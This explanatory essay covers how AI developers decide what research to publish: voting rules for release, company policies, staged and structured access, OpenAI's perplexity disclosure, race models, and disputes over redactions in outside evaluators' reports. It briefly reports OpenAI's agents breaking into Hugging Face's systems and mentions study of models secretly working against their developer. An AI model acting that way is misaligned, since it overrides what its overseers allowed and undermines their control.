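| Rule for 20 independent judges | Chance that a dangerous result appears | Chance that a harmless result stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can publish | 64% | Almost zero |
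| Any one can block | Almost zero | 64% |
| More than half must agree to publish | Almost zero | Almost zero |

A majority vote doesn't need 20 people, since a panel of five would make the wrong decision only about 0.1 percent of the time. But this assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent. If they all rely on the same flawed memo, the whole panel may be wrong 5 percent of the time, and adding members won't help. Five employees of one company are also likely to share its blind spots.

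The unilateralist's curse weakens the case for restraint by a single group. If one of the 20 groups withholds the method, there is still a 62 percent chance that at least one of the other 19 will publish it. Restraint is much more useful when groups can coordinate, as Breit's committee did for American physicists in 1940. Joliot-Curie's refusal a year earlier shows how one group can undo an agreement, although he may have judged the danger differently from Szilard rather than simply made an error.

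Wrongly withholding a paper is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing it, because the group can still publish later but can't undo publication. In a close case this is a reason to wait, provided somebody reconsiders the decision. Otherwise a temporary delay can become permanent through neglect.

### Who should decide

The main candidates have different knowledge, interests and powers.

| Decider | Main strength | Main weakness |
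|---|---|---|
| Author | Knows the work best | Wants credit for publishing |
| Employer | Can enforce a decision on all its researchers | May profit from secrecy or from publicity |
| Journal or conference | Compares many papers and can call on outside experts | Sees only what authors submit |
| Independent panel | Has no direct stake | Needs access to secret work and may lack power |
| State | Can compel obedience and may know about threats | May hide embarrassing results or favor military uses |

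Authors have to decide first whether to withhold a result, because nobody else knows it exists. They may not know how to weigh their duty to produce knowledge against their duties to society. The philosopher Vincenzo Politi (2024), in *The collective responsibilities of science*, argues that scientists can reconcile these duties better as a community than as individuals. People seem increasingly to expect scientists to reconcile them. Heather Douglas (2021), in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, finds that recent statements of scientists' duties connect the freedom to do research with social responsibility, whereas for much of the twentieth century people treated the two as opposed.

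Employers can prevent the unilateralist's curse among their own staff, but not among competing companies. Employers also usually have an obvious stake in the outcome. The GPT-4 report gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding the same details, so readers couldn't tell whether safety alone would have been enough.

Journals have rarely used their power to refuse dangerous papers. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, editors who received worrying virus papers almost always published them in full, often after asking for more details about safety precautions. Miller and Selgelid doubt that editors, or scientists in general, are especially qualified to judge security risks. Conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their work, have tried ethics reviews. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, received over 9,000 papers, sent 13 with good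 technical reviews to ethics reviewers, and rejected four of those on ethical grounds. But researchers can still post a rejected paper online, and a conference has no influence over a company that never submits its work.

An independent panel comes closest to meeting the requirement that reviewers have no stake in the decision. The H5N1 board showed that a panel can change its mind when it learns more, but can do little if it sees only finished work. Panels may also be biased toward blocking papers, because the public would blame the members for approving a paper that led to a disaster, while few people would learn about a useful paper they had blocked. Publishing the number of papers a panel blocks, and requiring it to reconsider each one, would reduce this bias.

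Of the candidates, only the state can bind everyone in a country, but its powers vary. Miller and Selgelid explained in 2007 that the US government could classify research it had not funded only if it involved nuclear discoveries with uses in weapons or information related to patent applications, whereas the Australian government could classify other private research too. Giving officials such power over AI research would create the danger behind Wilholt's political argument, since a government could suppress evidence that its own AI systems were unsafe. Kitcher hopes for more democratic control. *Science and the Common Good* (2002) describes his ideal of "well-ordered science", in which public deliberation guides what scientists study and how people apply it. This may work for setting priorities, but the public can't deliberate about a secret method without learning what it is.

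The best arrangement for AI companies is probably for authors to point out possible dangers and for the company to decide whether to publish ordinary papers. If the company wanted to withhold a result for safety, a panel of outsiders it neither chose nor paid would examine the result in confidence and report publicly whether the safety reason was sound. If the panel disagreed, the company could still keep the method as a trade secret, but it could no longer present this as a sacrifice for the public. The state would step in only for the few results that could do severe harm if one careless company published them, and courts would need the power to review the state's decisions.

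### What four organizations promised

Several AI organizations have announced publication policies based on safety. Their policies mostly leave the decision with the employer.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, adopted the strictest policy. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its results would stay secret unless it explicitly decided to release them. He feared that some might help others build more powerful systems, and he wanted researchers to be able to pursue an idea without first worrying whether it was safe to share. In 2020 MIRI reported that this line of research had largely failed. Outsiders couldn't tell whether criticism would have saved it or exposed its problems sooner. In 2024 MIRI began to prioritize policy and public communication. It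 now tries to persuade governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, which requires it to share its arguments but not its old research.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less overall but share more research on safety, policy and standards. The charter didn't say who would judge whether a result was dangerous or how outsiders could check. OpenAI now keeps the training methods of its leading models secret while releasing some open-weight models, safety research and mathematical results from an unreleased model. These choices are easier to explain by a mixture of safety, competition and publicity than by the charter alone.

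Anthropic's 2023 policy was more specific. The company would generally not publish capabilities research but would publish safety research that it thought would help the field. Its later practice broadly fits this. It publishes a great deal about how to understand and test models but very little about how it trains Claude to be more capable. The exceptions are mainly practical, such as advice to customers on building AI agents, which makes its models more useful. A company that wanted to protect its most valuable secrets and improve its reputation would choose the same policy. No outside body decides which of Anthropic's results are too dangerous to publish.

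The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits, tried to change practices across the field. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), it asked researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, and research leaders to look for such harms early and praise staff who found them. It also asked conferences to assess risk separately from scientific quality, so that strong papers would still be checked for possible harms. These recommendations were voluntary. In 2023 the group published guidance on releasing finished models, which recommended that developers take more precautions with more capable ones. By then, the companies training those models were publishing fewer of the kinds of papers covered by the 2021 recommendations.

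## Sharing part of the work, or sharing it with a few

A developer that doesn't want to publish a result in full can publish it later, publish only some of it, or show it to a few people. Showing it to a few people has a legal advantage, because the developer can usually keep trade secret protection if those people have signed confidentiality agreements.

### Waiting and releasing in stages

Delay helps only if defenders use the time before attackers find the result themselves, and a developer that sets its own deadline can keep postponing it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software, fixes the date in advance. It normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw. If the maker meets that deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install the repair; otherwise, it publishes the flaw when the 90 days end. Nobody holds an AI company to a date when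 it delays its own paper. Delay is worse when the company has already announced its conclusion, as OpenAI had with the Yang–Mills proof.

Developers can also release a system in stages and watch what people do with each version. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version with 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, OpenAI and its research partners looked for misuse and tested how convincing the text was. People in one survey rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. OpenAI also reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse by then.

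This approach relies on the smaller version being a good guide to the larger one. GPT-2's smaller versions were a good guide to how credible the larger ones' text would be, but a larger model may have abilities that the smaller one lacks. Other people can build their own version while the developer waits, as the two students at Brown did. A developer can cancel later stages, but it can't take back weights it has already released.

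### Access without the weights

A developer can let people use a system but keep the weights, so that it can still refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the system. Toby Shevlane recommended this in *Structured Access* (2022) as an alternative to releasing AI software for anyone to download. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 this way since 2020.

Structured access protects a model's weights well but its abilities less well, since customers can get around safeguards or train another model on its answers. It also limits research. Someone studying why a model lies may need to see its internal calculations, retrain it, or compare it with earlier versions, which ordinary customers can't do. Researchers who test safeguards by trying to break them may also lose their accounts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes a 2024 open letter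 in which researchers asked AI companies to promise legal and technical protection for such work.

A developer may want to protect its weights, while an evaluator wants to protect its test questions, because a developer that knew them could train the model to pass. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini that protected both. The nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted its questions and sent them to an enclave that also held Google's weights. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that the computer's owner can't look into. The hardware certified which program was running there, so both sides could approve it beforehand, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers. AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report and no safety score for Gemini was published, so the public learned only that such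 a test is possible.

Researchers can publish a paper and leave its dangerous details with a third party. Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could help someone evade this screening. Before the paper came out, they worked with the makers of the software to improve it. The paper explains the weakness and the improvement but omits data and code that could help an attacker. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, holds this material, sorts it by how dangerous it is, and checks who is requesting it and why.

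The editors who handled the bird flu papers in 2011 had wanted a system like this, but none existed. Such a system can still fail if the nonprofit approves the wrong person or turns away a capable researcher who has no well-known employer, or if an approved person leaks the material. It also suits biology better than AI capabilities research. The makers of screening software wanted to fix the flaw and had little reason to exploit it. But many of the people best able to check a cheaper training method work for competitors, who would gain just by seeing it.

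### OpenAI's perplexity scores

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published scores showing how well the company's models, from GPT-3.5 to unreleased systems, had learned to predict text. Competitors wanted to know these scores. Pachocki kept the training methods secret.

The scores concern pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. To measure progress, OpenAI tests each model on material kept out of its training, in this case part of the company's own computer code. For every token, it looks at the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and a lower score is better. The conversion is

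perplexity = e^(log-perplexity).

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki did not say which logarithm he used, so the conversions below assume the natural logarithm, which is usual in machine learning.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
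| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that solved open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects major new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2 | 50% |

These small differences compound over a passage. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct token only 16 percent more probable on average, but over 100 tokens the later model gives the whole correct sequence a probability more than three million times higher.

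Pachocki argued that large new abilities have come from progress on this measure, although nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which score. He thinks AI could produce a rush of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than it improves the methods for controlling models. He therefore wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will exceed until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning. They would agree on other limits after the first. PYMNTS notes that he proposed neither a first limit nor a date.

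Pachocki admitted that the scores show competitors where OpenAI stands. They also reveal something about how it got there. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come after pretraining. The score then improved sharply. Pachocki attributed the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and to a smaller extent to automation. A competitor could use this information to decide where to spend its research budget.

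### Objections and rivals' responses

Scores from different companies are hard to compare. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 400-byte file equally well, with negative natural logarithms that add up to 80 for the whole file. If one company's software divides the file into 100 tokens and the other's into 80, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing by bytes instead gives both models the same score, about 0.29 bits per byte. But dividing by bytes doesn't help if the companies test their models on different material, or if one model has trained on text much like the test.

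Even one company's scores may mislead. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of measurement, and another concern is that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Pachocki also acknowledged that some of the material must be impossible to predict, and nobody knows how much. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 closes half the remaining gap if the best possible score is 0.60, but only about a sixth of it if the best possible score is 0.30. A limit of 0.68 could therefore be near the end of this kind of progress or far from it.

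The measure also misses what happens after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason at length makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity, as Pachocki conceded, so a company could stop at an agreed limit and still make its models stronger. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model that predicts text well can also be good at predicting common mistakes.

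Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its scores. The test material and the newest models are private. Microsoft, a longtime partner of OpenAI, got permission to use the material on its own MAI-2 Base model and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because the two models divide text into tokens the same way. This shows that another company can run the test, but Microsoft did not run it on OpenAI's model.

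Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, praised the disclosure and suggested that companies without these advantages might compare bits per byte on new test material. Anthropic had not published comparable scores when Mowshowitz wrote about the disclosure. He called on it to do so, but his own view was that legal restrictions following its stock market debut might prevent this until December 14. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that such scores can't be very sensitive commercially if OpenAI was willing to release them. But Pachocki did see a drawback to publication, although he thought the benefit was greater. A company in a different competitive position might not agree.

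### Whether rivals should know where they stand

Bostrom's doubts about openness on capabilities are related to a model he had published with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, which would count against OpenAI's disclosure.

In the model, each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and winning without one is worth 1. If a rival wins without a disaster, a team gets 1 minus its enmity.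 Enmity is 1 for a team that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, and 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and the maximum capability is 2. If each team knows both capabilities, the weaker team has nothing to lose by cutting its safety to zero, so it does. The stronger team can then set its safety level equal to its lead and still win. The chance of disaster is 90 percent if its lead is 0.1 and falls to zero if its lead is 1 or more. The average over all possible leads is 42 percent.

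If the teams know only their own capabilities, each does best by choosing a safety level equal to half its capability, and the average chance of disaster is 33 percent. If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, both choose full safety, because the added danger from a small cut in safety would cancel out the benefit of a better chance of winning.

| What the teams know | Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | Maximum capability 1, enmity 0.5 |
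|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

AI companies already know a lot about their own models, so OpenAI's disclosure moves them from the second row towards the third. In the first example this makes a disaster more likely, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman warned. But their equations give the opposite result with a lower maximum and less enmity, as in the last column. Knowing nothing is safest in both examples, but competing companies can't return to that state.

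In a later model, the effect can go either way. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for races in which the better performer doesn't always win. They found that teams act more safely when they learn that their capabilities are far apart and less safely when they learn that they are close. Making capabilities public can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which response is stronger. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to make victory likely.

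The effect on OpenAI therefore depends on the other companies' scores. Microsoft's score suggests that its base model is well behind OpenAI's newest, so in these models the comparison should relieve pressure on OpenAI. A score from Anthropic close to 0.76 might increase it. The models also leave out two benefits of disclosure that Pachocki hoped for: governments and the public can prepare for what is coming, and companies can find out whether their rivals are keeping an agreement.

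Suppose a binding agreement prevents both teams in the first example from choosing a safety level below 0.8. The weaker team chooses 0.8, and the stronger team, with a lead of 0.1, can choose 0.9 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 90 to 10 percent, even though both teams know exactly how close the race is. Under such a limit, publishing scores could do more good than harm, because neither team can respond to a small gap by abandoning safety.

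Real companies would need somebody to measure their models, a penalty large enough to deter them from breaking the agreement, and some way to cover progress after pretraining. Scaling laws would help, since a company can often predict a model's final score before the main training run starts, when an inspector could still object. An agreement among a few American companies wouldn't bind developers elsewhere, and if it restrained competition, it might need government approval to avoid antitrust trouble. Pachocki's proposal includes none of these mechanisms yet, so for now it has the effects of disclosure but not those of a limit.

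### What outside evaluators may publish

A limit would require outsiders to report what they found inside a company, and in the autumn of 2026 companies and evaluators were arguing about such reporting. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said these evaluators should have "editorial independence".

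More than 100 researchers and practitioners, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated September 18. They wanted evaluators embedded in AI companies to be financially independent of those companies, to have the same access as senior employees doing similar work, and to be safe from retaliation. They also asked companies to bring in several organizations with different views. Evaluators would publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited process in which a company could redact only what it needed to protect a few interests, including intellectual property, privacy and public safety.

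Later that month, leading AI executives signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent evaluation but did not specify how the evaluation should work. Without uniform rules, evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking much more control than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said that as recently as October 5 both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Reuters also saw a contract that barred evaluators from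 publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that it let evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Even by these accounts, the companies keep a good deal of control. The same facts can be valuable to a competitor and necessary for judging a risk, so a company that removes trade secrets from a report can also remove much of the evidence.

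Evaluators may also hold back without anyone ordering them to. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that July. They told Reuters that they changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. Apart from the redactions, they said, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents influenced how they wrote and edited the report.

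By October 15 Anthropic had agreed to new terms with METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees got office space, company computers, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to the architecture of its models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticize these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Newer evaluators start with less access and need approval to publish.

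### A report with its best evidence removed

METR's November report on Anthropic showed that a company can hide a lot without vetoing a conclusion. After 11 weeks inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR thought most of this acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

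Readers could see the conclusion but not most of the evidence METR had found most convincing. A German translation of the report, uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, sets out the terms. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted information. These terms allowed more than the narrow redactions Anthropic described in October, perhaps because the work had begun in August. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR replied with a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal.

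The missing evidence matters because it bears on whether Anthropic had reached a threshold it set for itself. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company had promised to take specific security and monitoring measures by the time AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached that point. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought it had, after reading the report. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, since METR found much of the hidden evidence open to several interpretations.

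Anthropic's reason may still be sincere. Evidence about why research is speeding up could show a competitor how to speed up its own, which would make the race closer. But this is another case in which a company would make the same redaction whether it wanted to prevent harm or keep an advantage.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information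 or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they gave evaluators less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

### What the law lets companies redact

Governments now require some of this disclosure, and some laws let developers withhold trade secrets. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report on each new frontier model before or when they release it. They may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and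 keep the full version for five years. California's law on training data, which xAI is challenging in court, has no exception for trade secrets.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have let state officials request a developer's safety plan with redactions only where federal law required them. The governor negotiated changes that brought the act much closer to California's law. However, it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the largest developers. Companies can still redact trade secrets from what they publish.

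European Union rules give officials more information than the public. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to keep technical documents that the European Commission's AI Office can request. Officials must protect trade secrets. Under the act's voluntary code of practice, signatories that develop the most capable models give the AI Office their full safety plans and risk reports. They publish only summaries of these, where the public needs them to assess or reduce a serious risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

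These laws mainly cover information about risk, training data and safety practices, which the public has the strongest claim to see, and none of them requires a developer to publish a cheaper training method. But a developer may still describe a fact about risk as a trade secret, and the laws differ in how easily anyone can challenge that description. California's attorney general could demand the original document in an investigation, while the AI Office can get it from the start. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but its power to enforce these rules against developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how well this works.

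### Who can check a redaction

Readers can't tell whether a redacted passage contains a valuable secret or an embarrassing fact, so someone who has seen the original has to tell them. In 2025, METR did this for a pilot report by Anthropic on the danger that its models might commit sabotage. It saw unredacted material and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025).

An evaluator with access to nonpublic evidence may not check every omission. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February risk report, relied partly on nonpublic evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report, but it agreed after considering later evidence, including its own tests. A reader who had only the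 published report might therefore reasonably have rejected the conclusion.

Companies can also limit what a public report reveals before it is published. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies then approved which nonpublic facts could appear in the public version. This probably persuaded them to share more with METR, but it gave them the final decision on each of those facts.

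American courts have dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. When a government agency withholds documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can order the agency to list each document and justify withholding it. The judge can also read the documents in private and order their release. METR's table of missing evidence resembles that list, but no judge reviews it. METR may say that a redaction weakens its report, but Anthropic can still refuse to remove the redaction.

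An independent panel could review redactions as well as claims of danger. Its members would need to understand what a competitor could do with the hidden material, and they could suggest ways to share more of the evidence without revealing the secret. OpenAI did this without a panel when it reported the computing power for its smaller models only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Anthropic might similarly be able to show how fast a measure had grown without giving its values.
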